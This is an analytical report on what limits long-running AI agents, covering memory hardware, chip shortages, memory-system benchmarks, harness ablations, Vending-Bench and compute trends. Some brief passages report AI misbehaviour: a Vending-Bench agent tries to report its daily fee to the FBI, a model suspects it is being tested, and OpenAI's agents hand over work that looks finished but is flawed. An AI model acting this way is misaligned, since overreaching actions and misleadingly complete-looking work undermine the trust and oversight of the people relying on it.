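| One HBM stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.2 s | 0.5 ms |
| One module of ordinary memory | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 6 s | 17 ms |
| One flash storage card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 82 s | 0.2 s |

Reading the older model's cache from a single flash card would take well over a minute. For the newer model, the delay is negligible for an agent that has been waiting for hours.

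DeepSeek uses all three kinds. It holds an active agent's main cache in HBM and keeps a copy on flash storage for at least 72 hours. The more detailed record of recent text is bulky and soon goes out of date, so DeepSeek keeps it in ordinary memory and deletes it after a few minutes. If the agent resumes after that, the model rereads the most recent text and rebuilds an approximate version of the record.

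How long a provider keeps the cache matters a lot for some designs. In the ten-day reproduction by Nijkamp and colleagues, the clock started the main agent 211 times, or about once every 68 minutes. A 72-hour cache would last through every gap between starts, but with a five-minute cache the provider would have to process the agent's context again nearly every time the agent started.

High-bandwidth flash, a new kind of memory, may ease the shortage of space. It stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks ordinary memory chips. Ma and Patterson put its capacity at about ten times that of HBM, with a similar reading speed, and *Hardware-Managed Heterogeneous High-Bandwidth Memory and Flash in LLM Inference Systems* puts it at 16 times. But writing wears flash out, so Ma and Patterson reject it for a KV cache that changes with every token. They think it would suit reference material that seldom changes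 and the model's weights, which are frozen during inference. If a model kept updating its weights as it worked, they would no longer suit flash.

### Giving every agent its own weights

A provider would need a separate copy of the weights for every agent that learned by changing them, so batching those agents would not reduce the amount of weight data the hardware has to read.

In the earlier example, four H200s served 64 agents with one copy of the older model. If each agent had its own copy, the weights and caches would take about 9,400 GB, or the memory of 67 H200s, and each agent would cost about 17 times as much to run.

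Newer attention designs make this penalty larger because they shrink the caches, so weights take up most of the memory. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network. If each takes one byte, eight H200s can hold one copy and the million-token caches of more than 600 agents. If each agent needed its own weights, the same hardware could hold only two agents. Other limits would probably apply before a provider reached 600, but the difference would still be large.

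A small adapter needs much less memory. If it has 0.4% as many weights as the older model, as in the earlier LoRA example, it takes about 0.6 GB, less than a tenth of the space taken by the agent's 20,000-token cache. But adapters are also the more limited way to learn. Hardware is therefore a real obstacle for agents that rewrite large parts of their own weights, but a minor one for agents that make small changes or keep notes.

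### What memory systems cost to run

Notes use hardware too, since a model usually has to write, sort and search them. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured ten memory methods on an H100, mostly with Qwen3-32B, an older open-weight model. The main test used 300 questions about five histories of about 360,000 tokens each.

Answering from a memory system can be far quicker than rereading the full history. In a comparison using one of OpenAI's older models, a question took about 38 seconds with the full history in the context and less than a tenth of a second with Mem0, which condenses a history into short facts. These times exclude the work of building the memory. The next table gives the full cost of the test, with rent calculated from Spheron's price of $2.98 an hour for an H100.

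| Memory system | How it works | Correct answers | Time | Rent | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Searches the text for matching words | 47% | 16 min | $0.81 | 582 kJ |
| HippoRAG v2 | Links facts in a network | 44% | 44 min | $2.20 | 1,339 kJ |
| Mem0 | Extracts short facts and updates them | 32% | 4 h | $12 | 4,878 kJ |
| A-Mem | Lets a model link and revise notes | 43% | 11.8 h | $35 | 14,864 kJ |
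| Letta | Lets a model manage its own memory | 28% | 14.4 h | $43 | 15,429 kJ |

Plain word search was the most accurate and almost the cheapest. Omri and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because many benchmark questions favor exact phrase matching, and word search does badly when a question uses different words or requires combining several facts. A better model might also have made better use of the elaborate systems. Still, the results are a good reason to try simple search before anything more complicated.

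The time matters more than the rent. Letta took about 13 hours to organise the 1.8 million tokens in this test. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens a minute would produce that many in 15 hours, so one chip could barely keep up with one agent.

A memory system that falls behind gives the agent out-of-date notes. Omri and colleagues simulated this by starting a new work session every five seconds. The systems that relied most on a model fell one or more sessions behind, unless the agent stopped to wait for them. Mem0 typically needed about ten seconds to update its memory after a session, but occasionally more than 100. For an agent with a one-minute cycle, the update would usually finish before the next step, but after one of the long updates the agent would start that step without its latest findings.

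Some of this overhead is avoidable. Building a memory mostly involves reading long passages and writing short records, and in the median system only 4.6% of the tokens were output. Users don't wait for the result as they do for a reply, so a provider can do the work in the background. Mem0 also left most of the chip idle because it made many small requests one after another. Ten copies sharing the chip did 9.6 times as much work as one.

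Storage space is a much smaller problem. The bulkiest system needed 62 MB for a million tokens of history. At that rate, the 260 million tokens of a 90-day run would take about 16 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The bigger concern is the work of adding entries. When a model manages its own memory, it has more old notes to check for each new entry as the store grows. Letta's token use rose steeply once a history passed 256,000 tokens. Omri and colleagues also found that none of the systems deleted anything by default.

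### Memory chips in 2026

This computing needs memory chips, which became scarce in 2026. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, was 369% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Shipments rose only about 4%, so buyers were paying about 4.5 times as much for the same amount of memory.

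HBM is a form of DRAM, made from the same silicon wafers as other DRAM. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that manufacturers have been moving production towards HBM, which sells for about 30% more. HBM could account for nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. Data centres are projected to take about 70% of the world's DRAM this year.

The shortage will probably last for years. SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make most of the world's DRAM, has sold all of its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. The article forecasts no relief before new factories open in 2028, when the industry's capacity should be about 50% higher than now. These forecasts come largely from companies that benefit when customers believe them and sign long contracts. Memory has also gone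 from shortage to glut many times, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) identifies later overcapacity as a risk.

Chip rental prices give a sense of what memory is worth to someone running agents. The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, but the H200 has about three-quarters more memory and reads it 43% faster. It costs $1.82 more per hour to rent, or about 60% more. Supply and demand for the two chips may differ in other ways, so this is only a rough measure.

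Companies are also trying to get more out of each chip or to avoid the scarce parts. In January, Ma and Patterson wrote that nobody had yet designed a GPU or one of Google's TPUs purely for language-model inference. In August, Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* announced the first test results for Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI designed for itself. Running a fairly small model, it produced more tokens per kilowatt than the commercial systems in the comparison. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan, 2026) describes a decoding chip that doesn't need HBM, advanced packaging or leading-edge processor technology, all of which are in short supply.

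Better software can help sooner than new factories. DeepSeek cut its cache to a quarter of its previous size within about three months, while the memory industry will need about two years to expand by half. However, savings of that size are harder to repeat once the cache is small.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

How OpenAI's staff use agents can show what people do with them when someone else pays. OpenAI values this use at its public API prices. The table's August figures are from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*, the September figures are from TechRadar, and the October figures are from OpenAI.

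| Use of coding agents per day | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Emberson fits a trend to this growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. That pace can't continue for long, since doubling every month for a year would multiply the total by about 4,000.

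OpenAI presumably spends less than these sums on chips and electricity, because list prices include whatever profit it makes on outside customers. But chips that serve its own researchers can't serve paying customers at the same time, so when chips are scarce, the lost sales are also a cost.

Most of the spending goes on running several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents simultaneously, and over 10% were running at least 16, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The report also says OpenAI's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day.

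If $2,400 pays for 5.7 agent-workdays, or about 46 hours, one agent costs roughly $53 an hour. At that rate, an agent working around the clock would cost about $12,600 over ten days and $114,000 over 90. The true rate is probably higher, because $2,400 is the median researcher's use, while the hours are an average for everyone, which the heaviest users raise a great deal.

OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30%. When OpenAI asked separately about headcount, the median answer was 40%. According to the Russian report, the sample was 101 people.

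The answers are good evidence that these researchers find agents very valuable, but they provide little evidence about whether computing power is the binding constraint. Respondents compared losing every frontier agent with losing part of their team's computing power, whereas identifying the binding constraint means asking which resource would help the team most if it had a little more. A household might give up 30% of its floor space to keep running water and still be very short of space. The choice was also hypothetical, and all the respondents work for a company that sells agents.

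The word "compute" is also ambiguous, because a research team uses chips to train and test models as well as to run its agents. A team that gave up 30% of its chips might have to run fewer experiments, fewer agents or both. The survey was about coding agents in general, most of which don't work for days at a time, so it doesn't measure what a researcher would give up to extend one run from ten days to ninety.

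### Does hardware stop a long run?

Running for longer doesn't by itself require better hardware. The context window limits how much text an agent holds at once, so the agent needs no more fast memory on day 80 than when it first filled the window on day one. As long as the harness compacts the context or starts new sessions, cost rises in proportion to the run's length, so a 90-day run costs about nine times as much as a ten-day run of the same kind.

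Hardware can still interrupt a run. TechRadar's *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* reports on a survey of nearly 1,200 developers by the software company BairesDev, in which 79% said they had hit a usage limit in the middle of a task in the previous three months. Providers set these limits partly to ration their chips. If an agent keeps its work in files, however, a limit delays the job rather than ending it. The agent can resume when its allowance renews, or immediately if someone pays for more.

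The chip time needed for experiments can cause longer delays. The ten-day reproduction by Nijkamp and colleagues used 2,215 hours of chip time to train the models it was studying, which would cost about $6,600 at the rental price of an H100. A training job that needs 20 hours would still take 20 hours however much the agent's memory or judgement improved. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI has warned that the supply of computing power, as well as the ability of its agents, may increasingly determine how fast its experiments run.

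For the most part, hardware determines how much long runs cost and how many a lab can do. A lab that can run 100 agents at once could complete 100 runs of 90 days in a quarter, or 900 runs of ten days. It will choose the long runs only if each is worth more than the nine short ones it replaces. At roughly $114,000 each, many long runs wouldn't be, especially if the agent might lose track of its task in the second week.

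Hardware would matter more if long runs needed expensive substitutes for good memory. Rereading the full record of a 90-day run means processing 260 million tokens, which would cost $260 at $1 per million. That would be affordable before a few crucial decisions. Doing it 100 times a day would cost $26,000 a day, about twenty times as much as running the agent itself.

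## What happens when one limit is relaxed and the others stay fixed?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran many experiments that changed one thing about an agent and kept the rest fixed, although most used jobs that lasted minutes or hours. Better memory helped when later work depended on earlier facts, but often made little difference otherwise. A stronger model helped in most settings.

If an agent in these experiments fails without any memory, we learn that it needs memory, but not whether better memory would take it further. Similarly, sales at the bakery described earlier would stop if both bakers went home, even though the oven is the binding constraint.

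How much each limit is relaxed also affects which one looks tightest. Suppose that doubling an agent's token budget adds three points to its score, and switching to a much stronger model adds twenty. This doesn't show that the model is the tighter limit, because a budget ten times as large might also have added twenty points. Memory, models and budgets have no common unit, so comparisons between them are always rough.

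### Changing only the memory

*SCLATE* (2026) is one of the broadest tests of memory. It ran ten combinations of harness and memory system with each of ten models, over 346 rounds of work in 30 simulated workdays. Every model did better with each memory system than with the same harness and no memory system. No single system was best for all ten models, so developers need to consider the model when choosing a memory system.

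*XferAgent* (2026) got a different result on GAIA, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching and using tools. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 48.2% correctly with no memory, and all the existing memory methods in the comparison scored lower. The best of them reached 47.5%, or two fewer correct answers out of 301. That method doesn't appear to have helped, but the difference is too small to show that it did harm. XferAgent's own method, which passes experience from one agent to another, reached 52.2%.

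The two results probably differ because the agents did different kinds of work. An agent on its twentieth simulated workday may need something it learned on the third, but most GAIA questions have little to do with each other.

What an agent chooses to save can matter more than how well it stores or retrieves information. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), agents solve a stream of small grid puzzles, and each type of puzzle returns later with a new input. Each request for feedback uses part of a fixed budget, so useful memories let the agent use less of it on later visits. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports that three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna saved almost nothing when left to choose what to remember. One loaded its saved skills on nearly all of the 175 return visits, but the skills contained only general advice.

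The researchers then had the harnesses save one working program per puzzle. With the same model and storage, this achieved between 17% and 62% of the budget savings possible from learning. These agents were therefore limited by saving the wrong things, not by storage or retrieval.

Another comparison from the same experiment is much weaker evidence. The agent solved the puzzle on 52% of the 46 return visits where its memory named that puzzle, and on 81% of the other 129. But the agent may well have written more about puzzles that gave it trouble, in which case those 46 visits would have been harder anyway.

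Small samples are another problem. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent that plays a card game requiring hundreds of decisions. Before each decision, the harness builds a fresh prompt from up to five layers of stored information, so the agent never sees its full history. Researchers can switch the layers on and off. The agent won six games in ten with a library of tactical skills and three in ten without it. If the library made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in its favour almost one time in five.

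Researchers at Meta left the main agent unchanged and added a second agent that watches the main agent's recent steps, keeps notes and occasionally sends it a reminder. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* reports higher scores on two benchmarks. But the second agent also adds computation and a second review of the work, so the gain may not come from memory alone.

### Changing the harness or the model

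*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two parts of a harness separately and together. One part splits a request into subtasks, and the other checks the finished work against the original request and repairs any defects. The agent had to complete 104 everyday tasks, such as revising a slide deck using information from Wikipedia. Every run used the same model, GLM-5.2, and another model graded the results from 0 to 1.

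| Harness | Score | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.771 | 28 min |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38 min |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 30 min |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 min |

If the two gains were independent, both parts together would score about 0.837. The actual score is lower, which suggests that the two parts fix some of the same failures. The final check adds two minutes per task, compared with more than ten for splitting the work.

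However, some of the 3.3-point gain from the final check is probably ordinary variation between runs. A check can improve the result only when it leads to a repair, and the harness made repairs on only about 4% of tasks in that test, or roughly four tasks. To raise the average by 3.3 points, each repair would have had to add almost 0.9 to its task's score, which is possible if the original work scored close to zero.

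Memory stayed on in all four versions, because without it the agent ran out of context or lost track of its work and couldn't finish. The experiment therefore shows that the agent needs memory, but it doesn't test whether better memory would help. Zheng and colleagues found almost no correlation between a task's score and the number of times the harness had compressed the agent's context. This is weak evidence that compression does little harm, since only 35 of the 104 tasks triggered it.

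They also kept the full harness and changed the model. Scores ranged from 0.613 with Qwen3.6-27B to 0.821 with GLM-5.2, a difference of 21 points, compared with the five points gained by adding both parts of the harness. But GLM-5.2 is more than 25 times the size of Qwen3.6-27B, and replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GLM-5.2 added only eight points. GLM-5.2 also took two and a half times as long per task as either Qwen3.6-27B or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of its advantage may come from that extra work.

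### Running a vending machine for a year

Simulated businesses test agents over much longer runs. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, restock the machine and set prices. Each run used about 25 million tokens, but the agent could see only the latest 30,000. It could save anything else in a scratchpad or one of two databases.

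The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that collapsed. Typically, the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. When that failed, it treated a delay of a few hours as a disaster. In one run it declared the business closed, found that it was still paying the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

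Backlund and Petersson conclude that these breakdowns don't come from memory limits. Part of their evidence is that the day sales stopped correlated only weakly with the day the context filled up (0.167 across nine models).

That correlation is weak evidence either way because it depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 on average but didn't fill its context until day 111. Without that model, the correlation among the other eight rises to 0.81. Even the higher figure doesn't show that full contexts cause failures. An agent that takes few actions per day gets through more simulated days both before its context fills and before the run ends, so the two dates tend to rise together.

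Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its context filled. This delay doesn't rule out forgetting as the cause, because the agent may have lost important facts gradually. Once the context is full, the agent loses its oldest information every time it adds something new, so we'd expect forgetting to cause trouble after that point.

The records of failed runs are better evidence. An agent that mistakes an expected delivery for a completed one hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini contexts of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more. They did only five runs at each size and the model is long outdated, but a small context clearly didn't limit its performance.

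More money didn't help much either. GPT-4o mini sold only slightly more when its starting balance rose from $500 to $2,500, and removing the daily fee didn't increase sales. Lowering the starting balance to $100 reduced sales sharply because the agent could hardly pay for stock.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and ranks models by their final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and better note-taking tools. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, each model's context holds only 69,000 tokens, so the output alone would fill it roughly 900 to 1,400 times.

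Newer models have nevertheless made much more money. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515. Andon Labs reports that the best models get good prices from suppliers and use their tools at a steady rate all year. In the 2025 version, every model used its tools less over time.

A larger context therefore wasn't necessary to run this business for a year. Memory in general may still matter, since stronger models may also write better notes. Staying coherent for a year was once the main limit in this simulation, but it no longer is for the best models, which now seem to differ from the rest mostly in how well they trade.

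The newest model doesn't always trade best. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $11,182 for the older Opus 5, although results vary enough between runs that the difference could be chance. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It bargained weakly and missed wholesale prices because its orders were small. It also suspected it was being tested, and took one supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. More memory would not obviously fix these problems.

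Success in the simulation doesn't carry over easily to real business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and run them with real money. One business selling printed funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503. Another had made four sales and lost $177. Real customers are harder to win than simulated ones, and even an agent with perfect memory can run a business that nobody wants.

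### Keeping or clearing what came before

Benchmarks usually give an agent a clean start on every task, but an agent on a long run carries its earlier files, notes and mistakes into later tasks. Researchers can measure the effect of this history by giving an agent the same tasks with and without a reset between them.

In *No Reset* (2026), Romain Froger and colleagues relaxed one limit and kept the others fixed. They turned two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which conversation history, memory, files and earlier actions all carry over. Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* that agents which scored well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable in these continuous sessions. Froger and colleagues then trained agents with reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tasks instead of separate ones. These agents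 were more reliable, including on kinds of task that were not in their training.

Voss gives no figures for the decline or the improvement, so it's hard to say how serious the problem is. The decline could also have several causes, because an agent in a continuous session has a longer context, more leftover files and more of its own errors in view. Still, if training on sequences makes an agent more reliable in them, at least part of the problem was that the model had never been trained to work without a reset.

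*CRONOS* (2026) found something similar in robotics. It compared robot-control models trained with a reset after each task and models trained to continue without one. In a test of four consecutive tasks, the two did about equally well on the first. On the second, continuous training raised the success rate from 26% to 40% for one model and from 18% to 33% for another, and the relative gains were larger by the fourth. Robot arms and language agents fail for different reasons, but in both cases a test with only one task would have missed the benefit.

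Keeping earlier work can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents on the same research tasks with the same time limits, either with everything from earlier tasks or with a fresh start. With their earlier work, all five found good solutions sooner on average. The effect on their final results was more mixed, depending on the agent and the type of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most and nearly caught up with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two best agents when every task started fresh.

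Relearning therefore slowed most of these agents but didn't limit what they could eventually achieve. The delay could still matter a lot on a long run, because an agent that saves an hour on every subtask can do more of them before its deadline. The result for Sonnet suggests that good records can partly make up for a weaker model.

Froger's agents became less reliable while *AutoResearch*'s found solutions sooner, possibly because the two studies differed in how their tasks were related. Some types of problem recurred in *AutoResearch*, so an old solution was often a good starting point. In a sequence of unrelated tasks, most of the old material would be a distraction.

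The quality of the earlier work probably matters too, but this is difficult to test. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents answer a long series of questions about data, building up code and intermediate results as they go. Resetting the agent's working environment once, partway through, helped on tasks where the uninterrupted agent had done badly and hurt on tasks where it had done well, probably because the reset removed bad work in the first case and good work in the second.

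Part of this pattern would appear even if resets had no effect. Suppose an agent gets about half the questions right on every task, with some luck either way. If it repeated the tasks on which it got only 20%, under the same conditions, it would probably do better, because its bad luck is unlikely to repeat. It would probably do worse on tasks where it had got 80%. *LongDS-Bench* grouped tasks by the same scores that it used as the baseline, so it can't separate this effect from that of the reset. Running each task twice without a reset would show how much of the change is due to luck.

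*LongDS-Bench* also found that agents took 4.3 fewer steps per question late in a task than early on. Some of this drop is sensible, since agents can reuse code they have already written. But if they also stop checking that code, an early mistake can affect every later answer.

### Supplying the plan and the knowledge

An agent can fail at a long job because it doesn't know enough, plans badly, or makes a mistake while following a good plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated mistakes of the third kind by supplying the knowledge and the plan.

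The task is simple. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so almost any error is one of execution.

Under the constant-failure theory described earlier, a model that gets each step right with probability p can complete this many steps at a success rate of s:

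H = ln s / ln p

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a job of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of completing about 693. A difference of less than one point on a test of single steps therefore allows a job ten times as long. Small improvements in a model can matter a great deal for long runs, even when they barely change its scores on ordinary benchmarks.

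Without written reasoning, the models did far worse than this simple theory predicts. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy per step fell as the run went on.

Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' history to test whether its length or the errors in it reduced accuracy. With a history of 100 correct turns, the largest models stayed almost perfectly accurate, so length alone wasn't their problem. Accuracy on the next turn fell steadily as the researchers added more wrong answers to the history. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model is more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own. Larger models were no less prone to it.

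Better recall could make this failure worse, because the agent would remember its errors accurately. Removing the earlier turns did reduce the problem. Asking the model to check its own answers didn't fully solve it.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Earlier errors may affect these models less because reinforcement learning has trained them to succeed at a task, not just to continue a text. It might also help that the harness removes their earlier reasoning, so they reason afresh at each turn.

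Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. The table shows how many additions each model could complete with at least 80% success. The last column is based on the assumption that errors are independent and happen at a constant rate.

| Model, with reasoning | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
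| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without reasoning, even the largest models in the test couldn't reliably manage more than six.

The ten-day reproduction described earlier has 14,400 one-minute steps. At GPT-5's error rate, an agent would complete all of them without a mistake about 23% of the time. Real steps are much harder than adding two numbers, but agents can also notice and fix many of their mistakes, so this figure is only an illustration.

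All of these models date from 2025. Leading agents now reason before they act, so self-conditioning of this kind should be less common. An agent that can run code would write a short program to do the sums. The best models on Vending-Bench 2 now work steadily through thousands of messages. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including GAIA and a simulated online shop. The drop in effort in *LongDS-Bench* also shows that agents in 2026 could still work differently late in a task. Execution probably still limits agents, but much less than it did.

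### More computation for the same agent

In the execution experiments, reasoning for longer before each answer increased the number of steps a model could complete from a handful to hundreds or more, but running the model several times and taking the most common answer barely helped. If hardware became ten times cheaper, an agent that used the savings to reason for longer might therefore improve a lot, while one that only used them for more repeated runs might not.

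A larger budget also doesn't help an agent that has already gone wrong. In the talk *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, METR researcher Becker (2025) says that successful agents tend to finish relatively early in a run, and concludes that making agents more reliable may help more than making them faster. Backlund and Petersson similarly cite an earlier METR finding that language models gained much less from extra time than people did.

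Both observations come from METR's self-contained tasks and date from 2025 or earlier. On a job with weeks of real work, an agent can't finish early, and its budget could run out before the work is done. None of these experiments varies only the token budget of a run lasting several days, which would be the cleanest test of whether the price of inference limits long runs.

### Have time horizons grown faster than computing power?

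The relationship between computing power and long tasks is also visible in the overall trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found that OpenAI's computing power for research and training grew at almost the same rate as its models' time horizons between 2018 and 2025. Their forecasts use a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

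If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every 14. One projection based on OpenAI's spending plans, which implied slower growth from about 2028, puts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the projected delay is seven years.

To check the rule, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Across about four orders of magnitude of training computation, models trained with more computation had longer horizons, and a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. But the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this decisive.

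Matching growth rates over time are weak evidence that one trend causes the other. Between 2018 and 2025, spending on staff and data also rose, and researchers found better training methods. Whitfill and colleagues deal with this by assuming that better methods come from experiments, and that computing power limits the number of experiments. The rule no longer holds if researchers' time or ideas are the limit instead, or if AI systems begin to do much of the research.

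Horizons have since grown faster than computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reports that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, while computing power had historically grown three- to fourfold. At those rates, horizons double 1.7 to 2.1 times for every doubling of computing power, up from about once.

The post attributes the difference mainly to reinforcement learning, which companies were expanding quickly from a small base, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate still amounts to about tenfold growth a year. A slowdown could have begun without affecting that estimate yet, and computing power may also have grown faster in 2026 than in the past. Some readers suspected measurement noise, because 80% horizons had been growing more slowly than 50% ones.

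Horizons grew tenfold a year while released models kept fixed weights and agents mostly relied on simple notes and summaries. So, at least on these tasks, developers could get agents to do longer work without first solving continual learning. We can't assume the same for a run of several months, which depends much more on memory.

The trend is also little help in estimating how much computing power it takes to run agents, because Whitfill and colleagues count the computing power used for training and experiments but leave out inference. A company could have plenty of chips to train a better model but too few to run thousands of agents on it for a month.

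### Changing two things at once

Few experiments improve two factors separately and then together, as the joint argument requires. *SCLATE* varies both the memory system and the model. *OneDayAgent* varies two parts of a harness but leaves memory on throughout.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) comes closer to testing how two improvements combine. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach two small models to keep their working memory in files, then tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Training raised the score of the model with four billion weights from about 8% to 16%, and that of the model with nine billion from about 15% to 28%. Memory training and model size look like complements if gains are measured in percentage points, since the larger model gained about 13 and the smaller one about eight. They look like weak substitutes in relative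 terms, because the smaller model's score doubled while the larger one's rose by slightly less than that.

The trained nine-billion-weight model also did at least as well as an untrained model with 122 billion weights, which solved about 22%, and it needs much less hardware. But the training used coding tasks, so it may have improved the models' coding as well as their memory. The agent replaced its context less than once per task on average, so the test was very different from a run lasting weeks.

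None of these studies combines better memory, weight updates and a larger inference budget on the same long task. The table below compares their results with those from experiments that changed only one factor.

| What changed | Result | What stayed the same | What it suggests about the binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory system (*SCLATE*) | Every system beat having none | Model, harness and work | Having no memory held the agents back over 30 simulated workdays |
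| Instructions on what to save (*Continual-ARC*) | Savings rose from almost nothing to 17–62% of what was possible | Model, harness and storage | Choosing what to save was a tighter limit than storing it |
| Size of context (Backlund and Petersson) | More context gave worse results | Model and note-taking tools | Context size was not the limit for GPT-4o mini |
| Subtasks and a final check (Zheng and colleagues) | Score rose from 0.771 to 0.821 | Model and memory | Some failures came from poor organisation or missed defects |
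| Model (Zheng and colleagues) | Scores ranged from 0.613 to 0.821 | Harness | The weaker models limited results more than the harness did |
| Access to earlier work (*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*) | Good solutions came sooner, with mixed final results | Tasks and time limits | Relearning cost time but often didn't limit the final result |
| Reasoning before answering (Sinha and colleagues) | Steps completed rose from a handful to hundreds or more | Plan and knowledge | Execution was the limit for models that didn't reason first |
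| Several attempts and a vote (Sinha and colleagues) | Very small gain | Plan and knowledge | More computation didn't help when used this way |
| Memory training and model size (*Coding Agent Memory Post-training*) | Each roughly doubled the score, and together they raised it from 8% to 28% | Test tasks | Both were limits for small models |
| Computing power for training and research (Whitfill and colleagues) | Horizons grew at about the same rate until 2025 | Nothing | The trend alone can't identify a limit |

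## Could poor judgement or the need for human review be the tighter limit?

Poor judgement and the need for human review could each limit a long run more than memory, learning or hardware does. An agent that remembers everything and has all the chips it needs can still spend ten days on the wrong experiment, or produce a report that nobody has time to check. Judgement is most likely to be the tighter limit in open-ended research, where it can take weeks to find out whether a choice was good. Review becomes a more likely limit as agents produce more work for people to check.

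### Where agents trail experts

Judgement here means choosing well when no test can quickly show which choice is right. An agent uses it to decide which experiment should get two days of chip time, or whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug.

METR included such work in the update Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Part of the gap with coding may exist because reinforcement learning is much harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

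The models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can pass the bar without anyone wanting to use it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

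Agents can also run short of good ideas when feedback is fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each one-percent gain in speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 percent. At the estimated rate, people would have gained about 4 percent for $10,000. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many weren't very original.

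The cost estimate is very uncertain, and newer models may do better. The human contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so experts often choose badly too.

Researchers at OpenAI report similar weaknesses in everyday work. According to TechRadar, their agents struggle with research judgement, planning experiments and producing reliable results. The agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need extensive correction.

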